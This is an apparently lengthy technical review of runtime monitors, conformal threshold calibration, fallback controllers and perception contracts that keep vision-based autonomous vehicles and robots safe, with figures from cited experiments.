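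The resulting monitor raised alarms mostly on clear afternoons, which matched the earlier finding about shadows. But the aircraft still strayed near the 1,000-foot markers, where black skid marks covered the centreline. None of the monitor's inputs described skid marks, so it could not have learned to react to them. The team added information about skid marks and trained another monitor. After ten time steps on a stretch with skid marks, the new monitor handed control to a stand-in for a human pilot, who steered the aircraft back. The monitor returned control to TaxiNet when the stretch ended.

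These are example runs, and Torfah and colleagues give no overall failure rate with the monitor in place. The method also depends heavily on people choosing the right features, as the skid marks show. A real aircraft could get the time of day from a clock, but it would need an up-to-date map of the skid marks or another perception module to find them.

Retraining was also effective. Fremont and colleagues trained a new version on the same number of images, spread evenly over the range of conditions. It met the requirement in 83% of runs and left the runway in 0.6%, although it still had trouble at the intersection. As with Uber's software, developers who know the cause of a failure may do better to repair the network.

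In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) guarded the TaxiNet network with rules about its neuron values that they had linked to large errors. Of 11,108 test images, 9,125 passed. TaxiNet classified the heading correctly, out of three classes, for 70% of all images and 76% of those that passed. Their counts imply that the guard rejected 1,143 of the 3,333 misclassified images, about a third, and 840 correctly classified ones.

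When an image fails, the system takes another, and it gives up after several failures in a row. The analysis treats these failures as independent, which would make the probability of three in a row 1 in 170. But a shadow that spoils one image will probably spoil the next, so a real aircraft could stop more often than the analysis suggests.

Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, gave the familiarity check a smaller role in its taxiing demonstration. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes three monitors that estimate the distance from the centreline using GPS, conventional image processing and inertial sensors. The system uses whichever estimate is most reliable and can slow or stop the aircraft. Another monitor checks whether the camera image is representative of the training data, which helps the system decide when to resume after an intervention.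 The team deliberately trained a network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Cofer's slides give no success rates.

Dividing the work this way seems sensible, since the three position monitors provide direct evidence of danger. It works because GPS and a runway database can locate a centreline, although they could not locate a pedestrian.

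### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) raise the main objection to familiarity checks in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They argue that a monitor should catch wrong outputs, and that unfamiliarity is only a rough proxy for them. They call an input out-of-model-scope if the monitored network gets it wrong. The same input can therefore be out-of-model-scope for one network but not another, whereas whether it is out-of-distribution is not supposed to depend on the network.

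The line between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is also unclear. Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of small photographs step by step, and the network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. These figures don't determine at which step the images stop being familiar. If the first step counts as unfamiliar, a monitor would reject a set of images that the network still classifies correctly 80% of the time.

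They tested the proxy under ideal conditions by simulating a perfect familiarity monitor, which used the true labels to reject every unfamiliar image and accept every familiar one. They paired each of three image collections with nine unfamiliar sets and used two networks, which made 54 tests. Of the nine sets, three contained new kinds of object, three contained altered images (brighter, blurred or pixelated) and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to fool a network.

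Even this monitor caught a median of less than 93% of errors in tests with new kinds of object, which the network is bound to get wrong. The errors it missed were on familiar images. It did worse on altered images and adversarial attacks, where it also rejected many images that the network got right.

The 93% probably overstates how well the method would work on the road, because unfamiliar images are far more common in such tests. Suppose a network misreads 6% of familiar images and all images of new objects, and a monitor flags every image of a new object and no others. In a test with 10,000 images of each kind, the network makes 10,600 errors and the monitor catches 10,000 of them, or 94%. If only one image in 100 shows a new object, the network makes 694 errors in 10,000 images and the monitor catches 100 of them, or 14%.

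Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that the best at recognising unfamiliar images were not always the best at catching errors. For example, a box monitor caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at recognising unfamiliar images. A developer who chose a monitor by its published scores for recognising unfamiliar images could therefore pick the wrong one.

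Their argument leads to a simple improvement, which is to build the boxes only from training images that the network reads correctly. Engineers normally use all the training images, including those the network misreads (127 of 50,000 for one network). Misread images often produce unusual neuron values that stretch the boxes. In the road example, one misread image with the values 9 and 1 would stretch the wet-road box down to 1 on the second neuron. Leaving out misread images raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no increase in false alarms.

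These experiments used classifiers for small images, and a detector in traffic may behave differently. But the logic of the objection doesn't depend on the numbers, and other researchers have taken it up. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of alarm thresholds, defines a good monitor as one that rejects incorrect predictions and accepts correct ones, whether or not the input is familiar. The dispute continues, as the title of *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) shows.

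For a vehicle, one could go further and judge monitors by the dangerous errors they catch. Torfah and colleagues come close to this by labelling their data according to whether the aircraft strayed from the centreline. A wrong estimate did not count as a failure if the controller still kept the aircraft from straying.

### Where the test evidence applies

Suppose tests show that a detector misses one pedestrian in 100. That rate applies to images like those in the test. If fog comes down, the detector may still do as well, but the engineers no longer have evidence that it will. An alarm then means that the test results no longer support the safety argument, which can be a reason to slow down even if the current output is right.

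In their safety analysis of TaxiNet, Păsăreanu and colleagues used the network's error rates on 11,108 images to calculate the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway. They assumed that the images in operation come from the same distribution. Without a check on that assumption, nobody would know when the calculated probability no longer applied.

Testing whether monitors catch wrong outputs doesn't remove this difficulty, because researchers can count only the errors in their labelled images. A monitor that catches 90% of errors in daylight may catch far fewer at night. Ferreira and colleagues, who share the Toulouse group's objection, still want developers to list the kinds of unfamiliar input a system may receive and include each in the tests. The right response also depends on the kind of input. A backup sensor can help with fog or a faulty camera, but not when a detector trained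 on people in summer clothes must detect people in winter coats.

The reply justifies having a familiarity check, but it doesn't show that any particular check works. For example, a monitor that measures brightness can confirm that an image's brightness is normal even if the image is unusual in some other way.

### Three monitors on a runway detector

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, let the two positions be compared on one task. They trained a small detector to find the runway in images from a landing aircraft and added three monitors:

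- The operating-domain monitor checks from the aircraft's position and angles whether it is on a normal approach.
- The image monitor checks brightness, saturation, edges and a measure of disorder, and rejects values that were rare in the training images.
- The box monitor checks the raw numbers behind the detector's output, with boxes built only from correct detections.

An output counted as wrong if the detector missed the runway, placed its box too inaccurately or reported a false one. The table below shows the results on 2,212 ordinary test images of runways that the detector had not seen before. The first three columns give percentages of all images, and the last is calculated from them.

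| Monitor | Wrong and rejected | Wrong but accepted | Right but rejected | Share of rejected images that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | – |
| Operating domain | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22 |
| Image | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21 |
| Box | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24 |

(The paper also states that the detector found 78.1% of the runways. With one runway per image, it must have been wrong on at least 21.9%, so the figures don't quite agree.)

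Together the monitors roughly halved the number of wrong outputs that got through, but they also rejected many images. The detector was wrong about 20% of the time, so about 20% of rejections made at random would be correct. The operating-domain and image monitors did barely better than that. Only the box monitor, which checks what the detector computed, was clearly better at picking out errors. On ordinary images, then, the results support Guérin and colleagues.

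The team then corrupted the images with fog, blur, noise and excessive brightness, and the ranking changed. With light noise, the detector was wrong on 31.9% of images. The image monitor caught all of these errors, while the box monitor caught about an eighth of them, probably because the noise disturbed the internal values it relies on. A check that doesn't depend on the network can therefore help when the camera or the weather degrades the image.

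But the image monitor caught the errors by rejecting almost everything. In the heaviest fog it rejected about 95% of the images, although the detector was still right on 71% of them. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such conditions are rare. The monitor's four measurements also worked poorly on images with a moderate frosted-glass blur. The detector was wrong on 38.6% of these images, and the monitor caught less than a sixth of those errors.

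The test used one small detector and synthetic images, and it counted errors per image without simulating a landing. Even so, the three monitors together discarded 39% of the detector's correct outputs on ordinary images. Dario and colleagues conclude that this many false alarms makes availability too low for safety-critical systems.

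## Specifying by example and setting alarm thresholds from labelled data

A familiarity check compares an image with the whole training set. An engineer can instead pick a few images that show one situation, such as a robot gripper holding a block, and have the monitor measure how close the current image is to them, without defining "holding" in terms of pixels. The engineer still has to choose a threshold for closeness, and can use labelled recordings to set it with a statistical guarantee. That guarantee holds only while the system operates in conditions like those in the recordings.

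### Rules built from reference images

Kapoor and colleagues build monitoring rules from such images in a language they call Embedding Temporal Logic. A pretrained encoder, a network that turns an image into a long list of numbers called an embedding, processes both the reference images and the current camera image. Similar scenes tend to get similar embeddings, so the distance between two embeddings roughly measures how alike the scenes are.

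The basic statement in the logic is a predicate, which is true or false for each image. The engineer supplies the reference images, a distance function d and a threshold ε. For a current embedding z, the monitor computes

δ(z) = the smallest d(z, g) over all reference embeddings g,

and the predicate holds if δ(z) ≤ ε. One close match is enough.

Engineers combine predicates with "not", "and" and "until". The formula p U q ("p until q") means that q holds now or at some later step, and that p holds at every step before then. F p ("eventually p") is shorthand for "true U p", and G p ("always p") is shorthand for "not F(not p)". A rule that the robot must reach place A and later place B becomes F(A ∧ F B). Temporal logics over detected objects use the same operators, but they need a detector to supply the objects.

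In the paper's worked example, the reference images show an object that the gripper has not grasped, and the rule G p requires the object to stay ungrasped. The threshold is 0.409.

| Time step | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest reference | 0.327 | 0.374 | 0.403 | 0.427 |
| Margin (0.409 − distance) | +0.082 | +0.035 | +0.006 | −0.018 |

(The paper prints the last margin as −0.019, presumably because it rounds the distances.) The whole rule's margin is the smallest of the four, so the monitor raises an alarm at step 15, when the gripper has the object. Unlike the braking rule's margins, which are in metres, these have no physical unit, so −0.018 is meaningful only for this encoder.

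### Conformal calibration

The threshold therefore has to come from data. One option is to try every candidate threshold on labelled recordings and keep the one with the highest F1 score, which is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of correct, false and missed detections. F1 balances precision (the share of detections that are right) against recall (the share of true occurrences that the monitor detects), and it penalises false and missed detections equally.

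For safety, a miss is often worse. Conformal prediction sets the threshold so that misses stay below a chosen rate α:

1. Collect n recorded runs, with labels that show when the situation was really present.
2. In each run, find the largest distance among the images in which it was present. That is the run's score, and any smaller threshold would miss at least one of those images.
3. Sort the n scores and use the one at rank k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ as the threshold, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

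With 99 runs and α = 0.05, k is 0.95 × 100 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score. If a new run is like the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and in 95 of them it doesn't exceed the threshold. So, with a probability of at least 95%, the monitor recognises the situation in every image of the new run that shows it. This holds for any encoder and any distribution of distances.

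The method needs enough runs to set a threshold. With 10 runs and α = 0.05, k is 11, but there are only 10 scores. A 5% miss rate requires at least 19 runs, and a rate of one in 1,000 requires at least 999. Each run must contain the situation, so collecting enough of them is hard if the situation is a rare danger.

The content of the reference images determines which error the guarantee limits. If they show a hazard, the monitor raises an alarm when it recognises one, so the guarantee limits missed failures. In the gripper example, the images show the permitted state and the monitor raises an alarm when it no longer recognises that state, so the same calculation limits false alarms. With a threshold of 0.43, the monitor would recognise the permitted state even more reliably, but it would not have raised the alarm at step 15.

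Failures are expensive to record. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) notes that most monitors that read a robot policy's internal signals set their thresholds from successful runs alone. Such a threshold can limit how often the monitor interrupts a successful run, but it gives no indication of how many failed runs the monitor will miss.

### How well the rules matched the truth

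Kapoor and colleagues first tested their monitors on a simulated car-like robot. They used 40 of 100 runs for calibration and the rest for testing, with α = 0.10. For recognising that the robot had reached its goal, the conformal threshold gave higher recall than the F1 threshold (0.93 versus 0.83) but lower precision (0.79 versus 0.87).

The result was less favourable for the zone around an obstacle, which is closer to what a safety monitor has to recognise. There the conformal threshold lowered recall slightly, from 0.94 to 0.92. In a simulated pick-and-place task it lowered recall from 0.999 to 0.883 for grasping and from 1.000 to 0.916 for placing. The method is designed to meet the chosen error rate, not to maximise recall, so calibration can lower recall if the F1 threshold's miss rate is already below the chosen rate. An engineer who wants fewer misses has to choose a smaller α and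 find enough recordings to support it.

The F1 version averaged 0.817 on three simulated manipulation tasks, slightly ahead of two distance-based novelty scores, which averaged 0.790 and 0.751. The average was 0.789 with conformal thresholds.

The gap was wider on real robot data, with an average F1 of 0.813 over five recorded episodes, against 0.390 for Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model that answers questions about images. But five episodes are very few, and this version of Qwen2-VL is a 2024 model with only two billion parameters. Even so, Qwen2-VL did better on the episode with the most phases, scoring 0.585 against 0.531.

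In a further test on 15 real episodes, the monitor had to recognise when the gripper had released an object. Recall was 1.000, precision was 0.162, and the output was right in 16.3% of the images, which is possible only if the monitor reported a release in nearly every image. Kapoor and colleagues explain that an open gripper approaching an object looks much like one that has just let go. They also report that the monitor got the order of holding and releasing right in every episode, but a monitor that almost always reports a release can hardly get that order wrong.

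### What a picture leaves out

"Released" partly means that the gripper held something earlier, which a picture of an open gripper doesn't show. The temporal operators can add that requirement, but they can't help if the encoder places open and closed grippers close together, and no threshold can separate two situations that have the same embedding.

An example image also contains more than the engineer means to specify. A photograph of a pedestrian on a wet street at dusk is an example of a pedestrian, a wet street and dusk, and the engineer cannot mark which of these matter. That depends on how the encoder was trained. In an image of 1000 × 600 pixels with a 60-degree field of view, an adult 20 metres away covers about 0.3% of the pixels. A photograph of the same street without the pedestrian could therefore easily be closer to the reference image than a photograph of another pedestrian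 on another street.

Reference images therefore seem best suited to situations that change how the whole scene looks, such as a robot arriving at a distinctive place. Kapoor and colleagues did not test the method on traffic. More reference images would help with pedestrians, but a designer who adds thousands of images is building another learned detector, whose encoder must also be trusted.

### When conditions change

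The conformal guarantee assumes that the new run and the calibration runs are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability is the same in any order. In practice, the new run has to come from the same mix of conditions as the calibration runs. The guarantee therefore does not cover a change of conditions, which is what many engineers want a monitor to detect.

Suppose the 99 runs were in clear weather, and 40 of the scores are at the threshold or less than 0.05 below it. If fog adds 0.05 to every distance, 44 of the 99 runs would exceed the threshold instead of 4. The monitor would miss something in about 44% of runs, although the engineers had asked for 5%.

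Detecting a shift in the data doesn't show how much of the conformal guarantee still holds. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a case study on COVID-19, standard indicators detected a shift in all eight prediction tasks, but they were almost unrelated to how far the conformal method fell short of its guarantee (the correlation was at most 0.19). *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) lists conformal methods that tolerate limited departures from exchangeability and others that adjust as the data change. The methods that adjust usually need prompt feedback on which outputs were right, and this is rarely available in a car on the road.

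Successive images from one drive aren't exchangeable either, because each is nearly a copy of the one before. Kapoor and colleagues therefore take one score per run, so ten thousand images from 20 drives give only 20 scores.

### Putting the rule into words

With a vision-language model, an engineer can write the rule as a question, such as whether anyone is in the car's path, and doesn't need reference images. Newer models are much stronger than the one Kapoor and colleagues used, but they are still learned perception modules without a specification, so engineers have to measure their value as monitors.

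*Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models of seven to eight billion parameters on 34,912 images from mobile robots. The models had to classify each situation as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. The best accuracy was 73.4%, but a program that always answered "safe" would have scored 71.6%. No model in any configuration recognised more than 1.06% of the 1,419 unsafe images, or about 15.

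The labelling partly explains this. An image counted as unsafe if, for example, an obstacle was less than 35 cm from the robot, and the models were not given the distances. They may have classified many of these situations as "potentially unsafe", which a cautious system would also treat as an alarm. Even so, the most accurate model, Qwen2.5-VL, identified only about half of the potentially unsafe images when given a history of 32 images plus LiDAR and motion data.

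Some models may hardly use the image. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) tested six open models on driving scenes and found that they made confident decisions even when given no image.

Navasardyan and colleagues asked 13 models whether a robot arm had succeeded in each of 2,197 recorded attempts at a task. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing gives 0.50. The models did well when success depended on which object had moved. None exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks, where success depended on whether two parts were in contact. When the evidence was ambiguous, they tended to answer that the robot had succeeded, which for a monitor is a missed failure. Cropping the image to the part that mattered raised Gemini's average by 2.3 percentage points, so part of the difficulty is that the decisive detail is small, as it is with a distant pedestrian.

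### Calibrating a vision-language model

Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) combined a vision-language model with conformal prediction in *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*. They drew the car's planned path on the camera image and asked the model whether the path was safe. A path counted as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds in the Carla simulator caused a collision. Qwen3-VL-8B flagged 4.6% of the unsafe paths and Cosmos-Reason2-8B flagged 39.1%.

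The team then trained a simple classifier on the models' internal values instead of their answers. They calibrated separately for safe and unsafe examples, gave more weight to calibration images that resembled the current one, and aimed to flag 90% of unsafe paths.

| | Unsafe paths flagged | Safe paths flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original answers | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| Qwen, calibrated | 89.6% | 51.8% |
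| Cosmos, original answers | 39.1% | 1.9% |
| Cosmos, calibrated | 88.4% | 44.5% |

Sensitivity improves greatly, but a car can't drive if its monitor raises a false alarm on half of the safe images. Only about one in four of the calibrated Qwen monitor's alarms was justified, in a test where 16% of the paths led to a collision. Collisions are much rarer on real roads, so a far smaller share of alarms would be justified there.

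When the team left out the trained classifier and calibrated Qwen's own probabilities instead, the monitor flagged 99.2% of unsafe paths but also 95.6% of safe ones. A conformal guarantee can hold even when the score contains no information. With a target of 90%, a monitor based on random numbers would flag about 90% of unsafe paths and 90% of safe ones. The guarantee limits only the misses, so the number of false alarms depends on the quality of the score.

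Another variant, which used one fixed threshold for unsafe paths, tested the standard method under new conditions. The method should have flagged at least 90% of unsafe paths if the data were exchangeable, but it flagged 77.5% with Qwen and 80.5% with Cosmos. The test scenarios differed from the calibration scenarios but came from the same simulator and the same three families of scene. Moving from a simulator to a street would be a much bigger change. Giving more weight to similar images raised both figures to nearly 90%, but Marques and colleagues acknowledge that their data may not meet the assumption behind the guarantee.

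Retraining the controller can have the same effect as a change in the weather. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to put a cube in a tray while a fixed vision-language model, Qwen3.8-27B, judged each attempt from a low camera. The simulator supplied the true results for training, so the arm was not rewarded for fooling the model.

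Success rose from 66.8% without training to 97.0% with it. In some failures, the arm held the cube above the tray floor and never let go. The judge accepted 31.1% of these failures without training and 50.0% with it. A larger share of the remaining failures had the cube hanging below the tray's rim, which hid the gap under the cube. In a separate test, the judge accepted 148 of 160 such cases and none of 160 in which the cube hung above the rim.

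Terrosi and colleagues had found the same pattern with emergency braking. Here, though, the whole system became safer, because undetected failures of this kind fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of attempts.

Guan and colleagues also tried stronger models on still images, with mixed results. Signs that the gripper still held the cube barely affected GPT-6 Astra's verdicts, but strongly affected Claude Opus 5.5's verdicts on the tray task. None of these experiments tested such strong models as monitors for a moving car, which would also need their answers within a fraction of a second. The poor results of the small open models therefore don't show what the best current models could do.

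### A fallback that doesn't need the failed perception

An alarm helps only if the system can respond safely. A drone whose vision fails above a busy road cannot simply land. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) presents a controller that always keeps a safe fallback available.

Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the vehicle to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. The Stanford version makes two plans each time. The normal plan uses the perception module's estimate of the state. The fallback plan uses only measurements that remain reliable when perception fails, such as speed, and must end in a recovery region where the vehicle can stay safe without the failed perception. For a drone, this could be the ground beside the road.

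Both plans must begin with the same command. If the monitor raises an alarm after that command, the vehicle is already one step into a workable fallback plan and can carry out the rest. If no alarm comes, the controller makes two new plans.

The controller allows for perception errors up to a chosen bound. For larger errors it depends on the monitor, which has to raise an alarm no later than the first moment the bound is broken. To calibrate the monitor, the team records test runs with the true state and notes a novelty score at that first moment in each run with a fault. Suppose there are 99 such scores and the chosen tolerance δ is 0.05. The monitor then stays silent only while at least 95 of the 99 are higher than the current score. If a fault occurs, the probability that the monitor misses it is at most

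δ + 1/(m + 1) + TV,

where m is the number of recorded faults. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the faults in operation differ from the recorded ones. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sets of conditions give to any one event. If nothing has changed, TV is zero and the bound is 6%. If TV is 0.3, the bound is 36%. The formula makes the cost of changed conditions explicit, but Sinha and colleagues note that TV has no tight bound without further assumptions.

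They demonstrated the controller on a simulated drone. In one test, the drone's vision failed while it was landing by camera. A conventional controller that relied on the position estimate crashed, while the new one broke off the landing and flew away. In another, the drone had to cross a road without landing on it. It slowed down before the road and crossed only once it had found a fallback plan that reached the far side. A controller that looked for a fallback only after the failure came down on the road. The drone had a perfect monitor in these tests, so they show only the value of the planning.

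The team tested the calibrated monitor separately, on an aircraft taxiing in the X-Plane simulator. The perception network had been trained on 40,000 images of clear mornings, and the test added rain, snow and darkness. The aircraft had to stay within 6 metres of the centreline, and its fallback was to brake to a stop. The error bound was 1.3 metres in position and 7 degrees in heading. For the novelty score, the team used an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images but rebuilds unfamiliar ones poorly.

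They calibrated the alarm on 100 runs and tested it on 900. The rate of missed faults stayed below the calculated bound for every tolerance they tried, and false alarms were close to zero for tolerances down to 5%. With a tolerance of 10%, the aircraft never broke its limits. In more than 80% of the runs where it stopped, it would have failed if it had continued.

These results are much better than those of the calibrated driving monitors, and the method partly answers Guérin and colleagues' objection to familiarity checks. The score still measures unfamiliarity, but the threshold is set using actual perception errors. The task was also easier, because bad weather affects the whole image and the calibration runs contained the same mix of weather as the test runs, so the conditions were new only to the perception network.

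For the car in the city street, the fallback would be to brake to a stop. The controller would always have to keep enough clear road ahead to do this, and it relies on the detector to identify clear road. If the detector misses a pedestrian and the novelty score stays low, both the normal plan and the braking plan pass through where the pedestrian is standing. A driver might also object that the system cannot return to normal operation after an alarm, which Sinha and colleagues list as a limitation.

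The designers also have to choose the error bound. As in the braking example, a larger bound makes the vehicle more cautious all the time, but a smaller one makes it stop more often.

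## Perception contracts, which derive error bounds from what the controller can tolerate

Sinha and colleagues had to choose how much perception error their controller would allow for. Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois calculates this amount instead. The group starts with a controller that is safe when it receives the true state, works out how wrong an estimate can be before the controller does something dangerous, and uses the answer as a specification for the perception module. The specification compares the module's estimate with the true state, so it doesn't refer to pixels. Carlone, a co-author of the fault-diagnosis study involving the deer, explains the appeal in Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*: "You don't need perfect perception."

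### Conformance and correctness

Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, call such a specification a perception contract. In the notation of the group's later papers, a contract M gives a set M(x) of acceptable estimates for each true state x. Let R be a set of safe states that the system never leaves as long as the controller receives the true state, much like the recovery region in Simplex. The contract must then meet two conditions:

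- Conformance: in every state in R, and under all the environmental conditions considered, the real module's estimate lies in M(x).
- Correctness: from every state in R, the controller keeps the system in R whichever estimate in M(x) it receives.

If the perception module's estimate in each state x always falls in the set M(x), and the controller keeps the system in R for every estimate in M(x), then a system that starts in R stays there. Meeting both conditions is difficult because widening M(x) to include a real module's errors also gives the controller more estimates to tolerate. No controller is safe if M(x) contains every possible estimate, and no real module conforms if it contains only the true value.

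Suppose a car must stay within 1 metre of the centre of its lane, and at each time step the controller moves it back by a fifth of the offset that the module reports. If the true offset is d metres to the right and the reported offset is r, the next offset is d − 0.2r. This stays between −1 and 1 as long as r is between 5(d − 1) and 5(d + 1).

| True offset (m) | Acceptable reports (m) |
|---|---|
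| 0 | −5 to 5 |
| 0.5 | −2.5 to 7.5 |
| 1 | 0 to 10 |

The example ignores the car's heading and how fast a car can move sideways. In the middle of the lane, the module can be wrong by up to 5 metres in either direction. At the right-hand edge, it can overstate the offset by up to 9 metres but understate it by only 1. A single error bound for the whole lane would have to be 1 metre, so a contract that depends on the state is much easier for the module to satisfy.

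### Lane keeping with a real network

In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues built such sets for LaneNet, a neural network that finds lane markings. Their simulated car drove at 2.8 m/s in a lane 4 metres wide and used LaneNet to estimate its offset and heading. They divided the possible states into up to 160 cells. For each cell, they used labelled images to find LaneNet's typical estimate, including its usual bias. A solver then found the largest circle around that estimate in which no value led to an unsafe next state.

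These sets are correct by construction, so the remaining task was to measure how often LaneNet's estimates fell inside them. The estimates were inside more than 90% of the time in several cells, but almost never around the centre of the lane.

A car in the centre of its lane is in little danger, but it scored low because the team had defined R by a strict rule, under which the car's tracking error (a combination of offset and heading) must never grow. In the simple example, a rule that the offset must never grow restricts r to between 0 and 10d. At d = 0 the only acceptable report is exactly 0, which no real module will reliably produce. When the team required only that the tracking error stay below a fixed limit, the low scores at the centre disappeared. The remaining low scores were for cars far to one side and heading further out, which are in danger. A low score can therefore result from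 the safety rule rather than from the network's errors.

Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading 90% as the probability that the car is safe. They sampled states and lighting conditions evenly, and a real car will not encounter them in those proportions.

Astorga and colleagues doubt that people could write contracts by hand. Their program proposes a decision tree as the contract, a solver searches for an estimate that satisfies the contract but leads to an unsafe state, and the program uses any such counterexample to improve the tree. One resulting contract requires the true and estimated headings to add up to less than 0.132 whenever the sum of the true offset, true heading, estimated offset and estimated heading is below 0.163. A solver can check this rule, but it is hard to imagine an engineer thinking of it, since it adds distances to angles.

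### Automated landing and the refinement of contracts

Hsieh and colleagues derived the size of each set from the safety requirement and then measured conformance. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) instead fitted the sets to the module's actual errors first, then checked whether the controller could tolerate them, and narrowed the operating conditions if it couldn't.

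Their main case is a simulated aircraft that approaches a runway from 2.3 kilometres away. A neural network finds known points of the runway in the camera image, and conventional software calculates the aircraft's position and orientation from them. The aircraft must stay inside a series of boxes that get smaller towards the touchdown point. The team varied the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun. Their algorithm works as follows:

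1. Sample states and lighting conditions, run the module on the images, and make each set M(x) large enough to contain a chosen share of the estimates.
2. Compute every position the aircraft could reach if the module returned any estimate in M(x).
3. If all these positions are inside the boxes, stop, because the contract is correct.
4. If at some moment they are all outside, stop and report the starting positions and lighting conditions as a counterexample.
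5. Otherwise, divide the starting positions into smaller groups, remove lighting conditions in which the perception errors are large, and repeat.

The team wanted at least 90% of estimates to conform. By Hoeffding's inequality, if the share that conforms is measured on ln(1/δ)/(2ε²) independent samples, it exceeds the true share by more than ε with a probability of at most δ. For ε = 1% and δ = 0.1%, this is about 34,500 samples, and the team used 40,000. After 12 rounds, the algorithm found a correct contract to which 92.4% of the estimates conformed.

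All 30 simulated landings in the remaining lighting conditions were safe, while 8 of 10 in the excluded conditions were unsafe. One of the safe landings left the region that the algorithm had computed as reachable, which could not have happened with full conformance. Thirty safe landings are compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%. When the team allowed a wider range of starting positions, the algorithm reported a counterexample, and all 30 landings simulated from it failed.

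The map of acceptable lighting may be the most useful result. The algorithm removed much of the dimmest and brightest light, as expected, but it also removed a region where the ambient light was close to normal, because glare from the sun hid the runway markings. Landings were reliable in another region where the ambient light was dim but the sun compensated. An engineer who wrote the operational design domain by hand would probably have misjudged both regions.

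*Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of the method that uses a Lyapunov function in place of the boxes. The function must decrease for every estimate in M(x) until the aircraft is within 3.6 metres of its planned path. The team applied this version to Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports in varying light and snow, and again found conditions in which the requirement held.

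The 2023 paper also covers a racing drone. Its perception was so sensitive that the team aimed for only 70% conformance, and reached 72.4%. All 20 simulated flights in the accepted conditions were still safe, compared with 1 of 20 outside them. This is partly because 93.6% of the estimates conformed during the flights in accepted conditions. The contract guarantees only that estimates inside M(x) are safe, so an estimate outside it isn't necessarily dangerous.

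### Turning the contract around

During a drive, a monitor cannot check whether an estimate lies in M(x), because the true state x is unavailable. Astorga and colleagues suggest checking this on test tracks where extra sensors measure x. The check catches errors that would be missed by only watching whether the car stays in its lane. For example, an estimate that does no harm at low speed on a dry road still breaks the contract if it would be dangerous at a higher speed or on a wet road.

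*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* makes contracts usable on the road by reversing them. For an observation y, the preimage

M⁻¹(y) = {x : y ∈ M(x)}

is the set of all true states in which y would be an acceptable estimate. If the module conforms to M, the true state must be in this set.

Suppose a module's distance estimates are always within 10% of the truth. If it reports a gap of 44 metres, the true gap is between 40 metres (44/1.1) and 48.9 metres (44/0.9). If it reports 11 metres, the true gap is between 10 and 12.2 metres. The car that needed 43.3 metres to stop should therefore brake at a reported 44 metres, because the true gap may be only 40. The range of possible true gaps (the preimage) narrows as the car gets closer, whereas a fixed safety margin would have to be large enough for the longest distances.

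For each image, the method takes four steps:

1. The perception module reports an observation y.
2. The software finds the states in M⁻¹(y) and discards any outside R.
3. It selects the riskiest remaining state, according to a risk function J.
4. The controller receives the observation that a perfect module would report in that state.

The software therefore raises no alarm and needs no separate fallback. It changes what the controller receives, and the controller does the rest.

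### The theorem and its assumptions

The paper proves that a system corrected in this way never leaves R, provided it starts there and three assumptions hold:

- With perfect perception, the controller keeps the system in R.
- The perception module conforms to M in every state in R and in every environmental condition considered.
- Any command that keeps the system in R from one state also does so from every state that is less risky or equally risky.

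The proof starts from the second assumption, which implies that the true state is in the preimage. The selected state is therefore at least as risky as the true one. The controller's command is safe for the selected state by the first assumption, so it is also safe for the true state by the third.

The third assumption is reasonable for braking but fails for steering. A car that brakes hard enough to stop within 40 metres will also stop within 48.9, provided nobody hits it from behind. For steering, suppose one car is about to cross the left edge of its lane and another is about to cross the right edge, and both can still recover. Any risk function must rate one of these states at least as risky as the other, and the command that saves the car in that state steers the other car out of its lane. The team chose the weights in their risk function by trial and error to satisfy the assumption,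 but no weights can satisfy it for both edges. The correction may still work well in practice, because a preimage will rarely include both edges, but the theorem doesn't cover lane keeping.

### Cruise control in fog and rain

The team tested the method on a car in the Carla simulator that had to follow another vehicle and stay in its lane. YOLO detected the vehicle, LaneNet found the lane, and a depth camera helped turn their outputs into distances. Three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers gave the 54 scenarios mentioned at the start. With the learned perception module, all 45 scenarios with fog or rain ended unsafely, and the other nine did not.

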